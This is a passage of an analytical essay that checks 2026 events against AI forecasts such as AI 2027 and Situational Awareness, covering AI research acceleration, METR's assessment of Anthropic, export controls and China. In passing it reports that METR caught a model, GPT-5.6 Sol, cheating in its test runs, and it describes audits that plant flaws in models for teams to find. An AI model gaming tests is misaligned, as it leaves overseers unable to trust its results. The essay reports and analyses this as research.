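To check Anthropic's prediction before 2027, Greenblatt worked out what 2026 should look like if it was right. He compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length, with powerful AI arriving in March 2027. On that schedule, AI would usually succeed at day-long engineering tasks by March 2026, two-week tasks by June and tasks lasting many months by September. By December it would have automated research engineering almost completely.

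He suggested halving METR's time horizons before comparing them with this schedule, because real tasks inside a company are harder than METR's. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Half of that is 6 hours, slightly short of the day expected in March. Astra, released in September, had a horizon of about a 40-hour work week. Half of that is 20 hours, while the schedule's figure for that time was many months. Even three months of work is about 500 hours, or 25 times as much.

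Greenblatt's own expectations were too cautious. He extended METR's trend to a horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026, and Astra's was about two and a half times that. Progress beat the trend, as Anthropic's prediction required, but by far too little. The prediction is open until the spring, or until July by Greenblatt's rule, but it would take extraordinary progress in the next few months for it to come true.

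### Robots and interpretability

The last two claims are for 2027, so neither can be scored yet. Altman wrote that 2027 "may see" robots that do tasks in the real world. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi called Altman's forecasts for 2025 to 2027 bold, except that Altman wrote "may" and used his terms loosely.

Factory robots have welded cars for decades, so Altman's claim, read literally, was already true when he made it. The rest of his essay suggests he meant something more general. He says robots are "not yet walking the streets" and imagines humanoid robots that drive trucks, run factories and build more robots. A fair test in 2027 would be whether one kind of robot can do many jobs in places that weren't set up for it.

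Amodei's goal for interpretability is more specific, but it is also hard to score. He wanted methods that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can tell whether a method detects most of them. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw and seeing whether others find it. In one such experiment, which Amodei described in 2025, several teams found the planted flaw, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. A convincing test would include many different flaws, and teams would have to find most of them by looking inside the model, with few false alarms.

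By April 2025, Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so by those numbers its researchers had mapped about 3% at most. Finding most problems may not require finding every concept. But in June 2026, METR still caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating by examining what the model had done in its test runs, which does not require seeing inside it.

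## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The boldest forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up AI research. Aschenbrenner reaches AGI by extending trends in computing power and algorithms. He then supposes that companies will run huge numbers of automated researchers, which could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less and lead to superintelligence. *AI 2027* predicts the same transition during 2027. If AI adds little to research, both still predict steady progress but give little reason to expect an intelligence explosion.

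Even AI that helps a great deal with research might not cause a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which improves AI further, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. Suppose each round of improvement doubles the speed at which AI does research, and the first round takes 8 months. If each round needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 6 and 4.5 months. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 12 and 18 months, and progress slows down.

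*AI 2027* tracks the first force with its AI R&D progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's multiplier rises on this schedule:

| Date in the story | Multiplier | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25x |
| End of 2026 | About 1.9 | 1.45x |
| January 2027, with a new model called Agent-2 | 3 | 2x |

The last column multiplies only the half of progress that Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute to algorithms:

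overall pace = ½ × multiplier + ½

By this formula, even a tenfold multiplier makes overall progress only 5.5 times as fast.

In late 2024, four researchers at leading AI companies estimated that AI was speeding up their whole company's research by 1.1 to 1.2 times. The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of its scenario, and in its February grading it put the speedup at 17% of what it had predicted. By November the group thought AI was ahead of schedule, mostly because of a single investigation by METR.

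### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR had started with a narrower question, whether AI makes individual programmers faster. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly ones they could finish in an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Random assignment kept developers from saving AI for the jobs it does well, which would have made it look more useful than it is.

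In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to its report on a second trial (METR, 2026). They had believed AI was making them about 20% faster.

METR's result is good evidence about the developers it studied and the tools of early 2025, but weak evidence about AI companies, because those developers already knew their projects well and had less to gain from help. METR also measured how long each task took, not how quickly the projects as a whole improved.

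The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (a 1.22x speedup) and the new ones 4% less (1.04x). Neither result rules out zero effect, and the interval for the returning developers runs from a 1.6x speedup to a slight slowdown. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates the effect at 6% for the whole sample and 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer.

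METR considers these figures likely lower bounds because some of the developers most enthusiastic about AI refused to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take 10 hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a speedup of 1.2x. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial will show no speedup.

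The time measurements had also become less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to report how much of their own time a task had taken. METR is now redesigning the study.

### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys avoid the problem of getting people to work without AI, but they rely on people's guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken. The first trial showed that such guesses can be far off.

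Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly growing speedups. In late 2025, heavy users gave a median estimate of 2x for Claude Opus 4.5 and a mean above 3x, which implies that a few people gave very high answers, according to *wunan's shortform*. Across Anthropic's surveys, the average speedup for coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. By October, staff put the figure for the most capable internal model at about 12x, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. But that figure came from informal Slack polls where people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

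Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the 4x figure because Anthropic had not explained what it asked or how long people spent answering. METR (2026) made similar criticisms of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Anthropic used this survey to argue that its models were *not* close to automating research, so flaws in these surveys do not always favor high numbers.

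The growth rate of the speedups staff reported is more trustworthy than the speedups themselves. If staff always reported double the true gain, the growth rate would still be correct. The reported gain over normal speed rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, doubling about every two months. The 4x answer concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The growth rate would be overstated if staff exaggerated more over time, as they might have when excited about a new model.

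The answer also depends on how the question is worded. In a broader survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median speedup of 3x but an increase of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Value rises less than speed because people who work faster often take on tasks that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way that month, found a slowdown, although it studied different people and measured time rather than value.

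### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, then asked how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

METR had unusual access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewing about 15 staff and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment and did not try out the unreleased models itself.

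Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's models had also improved rather slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate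 the later change.

Over a single year, a lasting acceleration can look much like a one-time jump, which would not continue into 2027. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview. The trend after the jump was still 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before, so most of the acceleration remained. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could argue from public models alone that there was only a jump, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

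The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors more important in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

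New training methods are another possible cause. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models explain less of METR's result than it might seem, because METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes their first year.

AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, the speedup has come mostly from people using better tools, but the intelligence explosion described in both essays requires AI that does the research itself.

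### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

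The public version also omits METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It shows one researcher's favorite explanation only as a redacted non-AI factor. Outsiders can therefore debate the benchmark trend but have to take the 80% figure on trust.

An earlier case suggests that the withheld material matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, the company wrote in the private version that the factor could plausibly be above 2, although it thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

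The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic warned in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

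### From faster workers to faster progress

A 12x speedup for staff is compatible with a 2x speedup for the company, but comparing them requires first removing the part of the 2x that is not due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to METR, puts the AI-driven part at 1.7x.

Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, it sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. If it instead caused 80% of the extra speed, the factor is 1.8 using METR's rounded estimate of 2x, or 1.72 using the benchmark figure of 1.9x.

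The next step is from overall progress to algorithms. Training compute grows at its own pace however much AI helps, so algorithms have to speed up by more than the total. If they supply half of progress, the formula for *AI 2027*'s schedule gives

1.7 = ½ × multiplier + ½

and the multiplier is 2.4. Cotra makes the same conversion for a full doubling of progress and gets 2.5 to 3. The half-and-half formula gives 3, the top of her range. The bottom corresponds to algorithms supplying two thirds of progress, and on that assumption 1.7x overall would need a multiplier of only about 2.

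The last step is from algorithms to people. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so someone who can program an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result. Cotra uses a standard economic model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

If everyone works four times as fast with the same chips, algorithmic progress only doubles. A multiplier of 2.4 therefore requires people to work about 5.8 times as fast (2.4²). The table applies the same two formulas to the other studies as if everyone in them worked in AI research.

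| Evidence | Speedup of people's work | Algorithmic multiplier | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, new developers | 1.04x | 1.02 | 1.01x |
| METR's second trial, returning developers | 1.22x | 1.1 | 1.05x |
| Anthropic survey, April 2026 | 4x | 2 | 1.5x |
| METR's investigation, AI-driven part, October 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4 | 1.7x |
| Anthropic Slack polls, October 2026 | 12x | 3.5 | 2.2x |

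Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between the two groups. The developers in METR's trial used the public tools of late 2025 on their own software, and the most enthusiastic developers had dropped out. Anthropic's staff were using a stronger, unreleased model about a year later, at a company that had organized its work around AI. No trial has covered people working in those conditions, so a small effect in METR's trial doesn't refute a large one at Anthropic.

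But Anthropic's staff probably overstate their speedup. One version of Lifland and colleagues' model assumes that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.2x in May 2026. By these formulas, a 1.2x overall speedup requires a labor speedup of about 2x, half of what staff had reported in April. The 5.8x derived from METR's October estimate is also about half of the 12x in the polls. Staff could have exaggerated about twofold both times, in which case the trend in their reports would still hold.

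The formulas could be wrong instead. Cotra argues that after months of fast progress the easy discoveries have run out sooner, so staff might need a speedup of about 10x just to maintain the new pace. That speedup would nearly match the polls. The result also depends heavily on how much computing power matters. With a labor exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a multiplier of 2.4 would require people to work about 18 times as fast.

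A 10x speedup is also different from ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination. Cotra compares the speedup to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect at Anthropic.

### Against *AI 2027*'s schedule

Lifland and colleagues conclude that a 1.7x speedup is 5 months ahead of *AI 2027*. The half-and-half formula also puts Anthropic ahead, but by less. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 once Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, so it passes 2.4 between those dates. This is two or three months after METR's estimate for October and the group's post of 10 November.

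By April 2027, five months after the post, OpenBrain has had a multiplier of at least 3 for about three months. An overall pace of 1.7x matches a multiplier of 3 only if algorithms supply 35% of progress rather than half. The five-month figure therefore depends on a different conversion from the simple one, and the claim that Anthropic is ahead at all is better supported than the number of months.

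Even that claim depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's pace is 1.3 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, the multiplier is about 1.5, the level OpenBrain reaches in early 2026 in the scenario. If the pace is 3 times the old rate, the multiplier is about 3.8, well above Agent-2's. METR would not have been surprised by either figure, so its estimate allows for AI research being most of a year behind the scenario or several months ahead of it.

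Other forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. In the AI Futures Project's own model, run less than three months before METR published, a 1.7x speedup by November had less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Such an unlikely result should have made the group doubt the estimate as well as the model, but they mostly revised their views of the model. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and METR's investigation is the largest single reason.

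## Government involvement, China and public attention

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both expected fast AI progress to lead governments to get involved. Aschenbrenner thinks the US government will eventually run the most advanced AI work. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government gets involved first, and the US government is still only a customer of OpenBrain at the start of 2027.

In *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to turn somber in 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project by 2027/28. He also expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, democracies to form a coalition, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He says the government need not literally nationalize the labs, which could work for the Defense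 Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies.

The AI Futures Project predicted smaller steps with earlier dates. In its scenario, China starts to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and builds a special development zone. Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. In late 2026 the US Defense Department quietly begins to hire OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In February 2027 someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but the president decides to wait.

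### Buying, regulating and controlling

Aschenbrenner wrote that the government would be "at the helm", which is a prediction of government control, where officials decide what the labs build and who may use it. Governments can also get involved through procurement, where they pay for a product and the company decides what to build, or through regulation, where they set binding limits and companies choose their projects within them. Graders often count any federal interest in AI as a step toward Aschenbrenner's project, including procurement and regulation.

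His comparison with Boeing blurs the distinction between procurement and control, but it also suggests a test. He points out that Boeing can sell airliners to anyone but stealth fighters only to the government. If a developer were allowed to sell an advanced model only to the government, that would be a comparable sign of control.

| Federal action | Type | What it lets the government do |
|---|---|---|
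| Defense contract with Anthropic | Procurement | Use the company's models |
| June 2026 order on new models | Voluntary review | Assess a model before release, if the company agrees |
| Trade commission's investigation of AI companies | Regulation | Demand documents and testimony |
| November 2026 rule on chip exports | Regulation | Refuse licenses |
| Request to pause cryptography research | Request | Ask |
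| Aschenbrenner's project (predicted) | Control | Decide what the labs build |

Procurement went further than *AI 2027* predicted. By May 2026, according to Dubach, Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and Claude had become the first AI model authorized for use on classified networks. This happened at least several months earlier than in the scenario, and more openly, since the contract's value is public. The authorization also suggests that the military adopted AI faster than the scenario's slow bureaucracy did, though it doesn't show how much anyone used the model. Even if the department paid the full amount in one year, it would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's run rate in the summer of 2026, so the department has little influence as a customer over what Anthropic builds.

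Dubach also calls Stargate "functionally a national-security" partnership in commercial form. That is a generous reading of Aschenbrenner's prediction, because none of the partners is a US agency. Congress had not supplied the money either. When Dubach wrote, its 2022 law to support chip manufacturing still provided about $50 billion, less than a tenth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

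Aschenbrenner's language did reach Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In November 2025 President Trump used similar language in an order creating the Genesis Mission, which put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work using AI for scientific research. The order left the development of AI itself to the companies.

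Federal involvement in model releases began with another order, on 2 June 2026, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order seems to have come more from worry about hacking than about AGI, since its other main subjects are cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

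The administration completed the details of its framework for testing AI models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It still had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the review involved. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain similarly shows its new model to security officials before any release, in February 2027, because it wants to stay on good terms with them. The real government set up a channel for such previews about half a year earlier than the scenario's preview.

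The Federal Trade Commission used an older power, its authority to enforce consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) describes an investigation of possible violations by the two companies. This is a dispute between the government and the labs, but it concerns how the labs treat customers, and the commission could investigate a company in any industry on the same grounds.

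The National Security Agency's request in early December is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) says the agency then asked them to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. A small group doing secret research alongside an intelligence agency is much like the core of his project, though a government running the project would not have needed to ask. The companies did not announce a pause, but said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

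Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028 and is hard to test before then because he expects the change to be sudden. He compares it to early 2020, when officials played down Covid-19 weeks before the country shut down and Congress spent trillions, so a calm 2026 proves little. But he also named events that might prompt the US government to act, including a frightening demonstration such as AI hacking critical systems by itself. The cryptographic findings, and the OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, are at least mild versions of that. The government has so far responded to AI's growing hacking ability with a voluntary review and a request, which is modest evidence against his forecast.

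The coalition of democracies looks further off. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would have run the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. Dubach reports that in November 2025 the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to G42, an Emirati company, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one. A year later the administration listed Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies, among the countries from which chips might leak to China.

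### Export controls since the spring

That list is part of a new rule, which means that one of the most common judgments of Aschenbrenner no longer holds. Dubach wrote in May 2026 that Aschenbrenner had expected the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports, but that it had loosened them instead. Dubach was right at the time. In May 2025 the Trump administration had said it would stop enforcing a Biden-era rule that required licenses for AI chips around the world. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, then began to consider such sales case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

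Export policy began to change direction ten days after the date of Dubach's evidence. Without the Biden rule, it was unclear whether Chinese companies could legally obtain the best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). On 31 May, BIS said that suppliers still needed a license for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips went, and that this had been true since 2023. The step was mild, and BIS (2026) also told legitimate data center operators that they could keep using the chips they had.

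On 16 November the administration went much further. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the main provisions:

- Anyone sending advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil needs a license, except US companies that run data centers there.
- Data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to obtain licenses.
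- Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

The second provision matters most for AI because Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not buy. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expected the rule to affect China far more than blacklisting any one company would.

Nvidia cut its sales more than the rule required. On 17 November the company said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth of such chips in the previous quarter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). By 26 November it had also halted shipments to all five listed countries except Brazil (The National, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown*, 2026).

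So the verdict that controls are loosening is out of date, although the policy allowing H200 sales to China has not formally changed. It is less clear whether the tightening supports Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected officials to act because they saw AGI coming, but this rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving alleged Chinese espionage and Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. The bureau's statement, quoted in *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), did mention "super intelligence technology", so officials have at least begun to refer to the idea.

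The government was also divided. Four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not, and Trump called both views acceptable. He was on his way to meet China's president when the rule came out. He has used technology restrictions ahead of such meetings before, and he could still bargain the rule away.

### China's response

In *AI 2027*, China's leader commits fully to AI in mid-2026. The country's companies begin to share what they know, and within a year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese developer. China has a development zone at Tianwan, the site of the world's largest nuclear power plant. The collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

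The scenario's forecast update for the second quarter of 2026 largely concedes this part. It calls the chapter on early 2026 very accurate but says the mid-2026 one "seems more of a miss". It says its writers are not experts on China but would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority.

China's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence than the lack of news. AsiaOne reports that in November about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several big internet firms had received about 10,000 chips each. Even if all ten had received that many, the stored chips would outnumber the delivered ones six to one. An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the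 stockpile had roughly 40% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center.

A government in an all-out race to AGI would probably have let those chips in. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on US technology, which could help it later if Chinese chipmakers improve, so the policy doesn't mean it is indifferent to AI. But the policy differs from *AI 2027*, in which China smuggles foreign chips and buys older ones because it can't get enough.

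China's plans also emphasize putting AI to use rather than a race. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes national programs to apply it in manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Private investment in China is far below the American level. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to spend a little over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four big US technology companies averaged about $100 billion each in 2025.

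Chinese officials' statements about AI have changed more than their funding. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), knew of no stronger language about such risks in a Chinese publication of that authority. The Party may therefore be starting to "feel the AGI", in the scenario's phrase, a few months later than the scenario predicted. But the policy that accompanied the warning was regulation. The planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards the same month, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

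*AI 2027* was more accurate about China's position than in its political predictions. The authors compared the best Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's general index of ability and found a gap of about four months. They had predicted six. They suspect, with good reason, that the index understates the gap. If China were four months behind, it should by then have had a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April, and they did not think it had. Brookings puts the lag at "several months or more". The six-month prediction is therefore about right and may prove slightly too short.

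The prediction of a 12% share of computing power is less clearly correct. The authors say they don't have a good idea of the true figure, but that 12% still seems reasonable. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* agrees that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and favors export controls.

China's share of chips is hard to measure partly because it depends on which chips are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States had not approved for China, were running in at least two Chinese data centers with links to Megaspeed. A count by location also leaves out chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies rent. If 12 of every 100 chips were in China and Chinese companies rented another 4 abroad, China's share would be 12% by location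 and 16% by use. The November rule would reduce only the share by use.

### Security at the labs

Both essays expected China to make up for its lack of chips by stealing from American labs. A thief could take a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the finished model) or its developer's algorithmic secrets. RAND, a research organization, describes these secrets as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems.

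*AI 2027* uses RAND's scale of security levels. In early 2026 OpenBrain is at level 2, which protects it only from low-priority attacks by capable groups. By mid-2026 it reaches level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Levels 4 and 5, for attacks by governments, are still far off. The authors now think that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached level 3 by then, because neither company was secure against current AI agents, a threat the scale doesn't clearly cover. The companies might do better if judged only on the security of their model weights.

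In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China "in the next 12-24 months", a deadline between June 2025 and June 2026 that has now passed. *America's Superintelligence Project* says China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs.

Outsiders can't check either claim. Stealing weights means moving a very large file, which leaves traces, but an employee can simply remember an algorithmic secret. Aschenbrenner wrote that one could pick up such secrets at parties in San Francisco. The small gap between Chinese and American models fits his prediction, but Chinese researchers could also have kept it small by reading published papers, studying American products and having good ideas of their own. The prediction may well be true, but nobody can fairly count it as confirmed.

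### Open-weight models

The size of the gap also bears on Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models. Labs used to publish their best methods, so anyone with enough chips could follow them, but they had stopped a couple of years before he wrote. He concluded that open source would "have a much harder time competing", and in *Lock Down the Labs* he expected a few American companies to pull far ahead, with secrets worth as much as 10 or 100 times more computing power.

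His own trend makes it possible to turn that lead into time. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, a lag of *m* months is equivalent to a disadvantage of 10^(*m*/12):

| Lag behind the best model | Equivalent disadvantage in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2x |
| 6 months | 3.2x |
| 12 months | 10x |
| 24 months | 100x |

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and a lag of four to six months means only a two- to threefold disadvantage. Some of that must come from having fewer chips, so the part due to secrets is even smaller. Other estimates put open models as much as a year behind, which would just reach the bottom of his range if secrets caused the entire lag. Most of the evidence suggests that the large divergence he expected has not happened.

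He was right that the best models would be closed. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the most capable models in its tests have always had private weights. Customers also pay a lot for that advantage, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate passed $100 billion in the summer. His forecast is therefore correct if judged only by whether open models have caught up.

But many companies don't need the best model. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, summarized in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and attributes the models' appeal to low prices, good performance and ease of customization. These few examples don't establish market share, but they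 show that Chinese open models were competing for ordinary business inside the United States, which would be unlikely if Chinese developers had fallen far behind.

*AI 2027* predicted more accurately, in a single sentence, that an open-weight model would match or beat Agent-0, the scenario's best public model of late 2025, in early 2026. That implies a lag of a few months, close to what the authors later measured. The scenario barely mentions open models after that. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes both essays for such omissions, mainly because the risks of an open model are harder to contain. A company can withdraw a dangerous model from its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

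The miss matters more for Aschenbrenner's argument because his case for an American lead depends on keeping algorithms secret. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that China can probably make enough chips and can build power plants faster than the United States, so the American advantage would have to come from better algorithms that the labs kept secret. If those algorithms are worth a factor of two or three, the lead depends mostly on chips, where he thought China could catch up.

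A small lead also weakens his plan for safety. He wants the United States far enough ahead to slow down at a critical moment, and gives a six-month delay as an example. He writes that a lead of two years instead of two months could make all the difference. A six-month delay would use up all of a four-to-six-month lead.

He has one good defense, which is that he said the labs would pull ahead unless their secrets leaked, and he thought they were leaking. If China kept up by stealing, the small gap is what he warned about. Some evidence points that way, since American companies have accused Chinese ones of training models on the output of American models. But the Chinese company DeepSeek has also published real advances of its own. Dubach concludes from its R1 model that algorithms spread through papers and reverse engineering, and better security would do little to stop either.

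This disagreement goes back to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Dubach argues that governments could control the bomb because it required rare materials, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights once they get out. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner's forecast, thought AI had a comparable bottleneck in the enormous cluster needed for training. Both are right, but about different stages, since a government can monitor a gigawatt data center but not every copy of the model trained there. Control over training would therefore give the United States a lasting advantage only if nobody released a nearly equal model a few months later.

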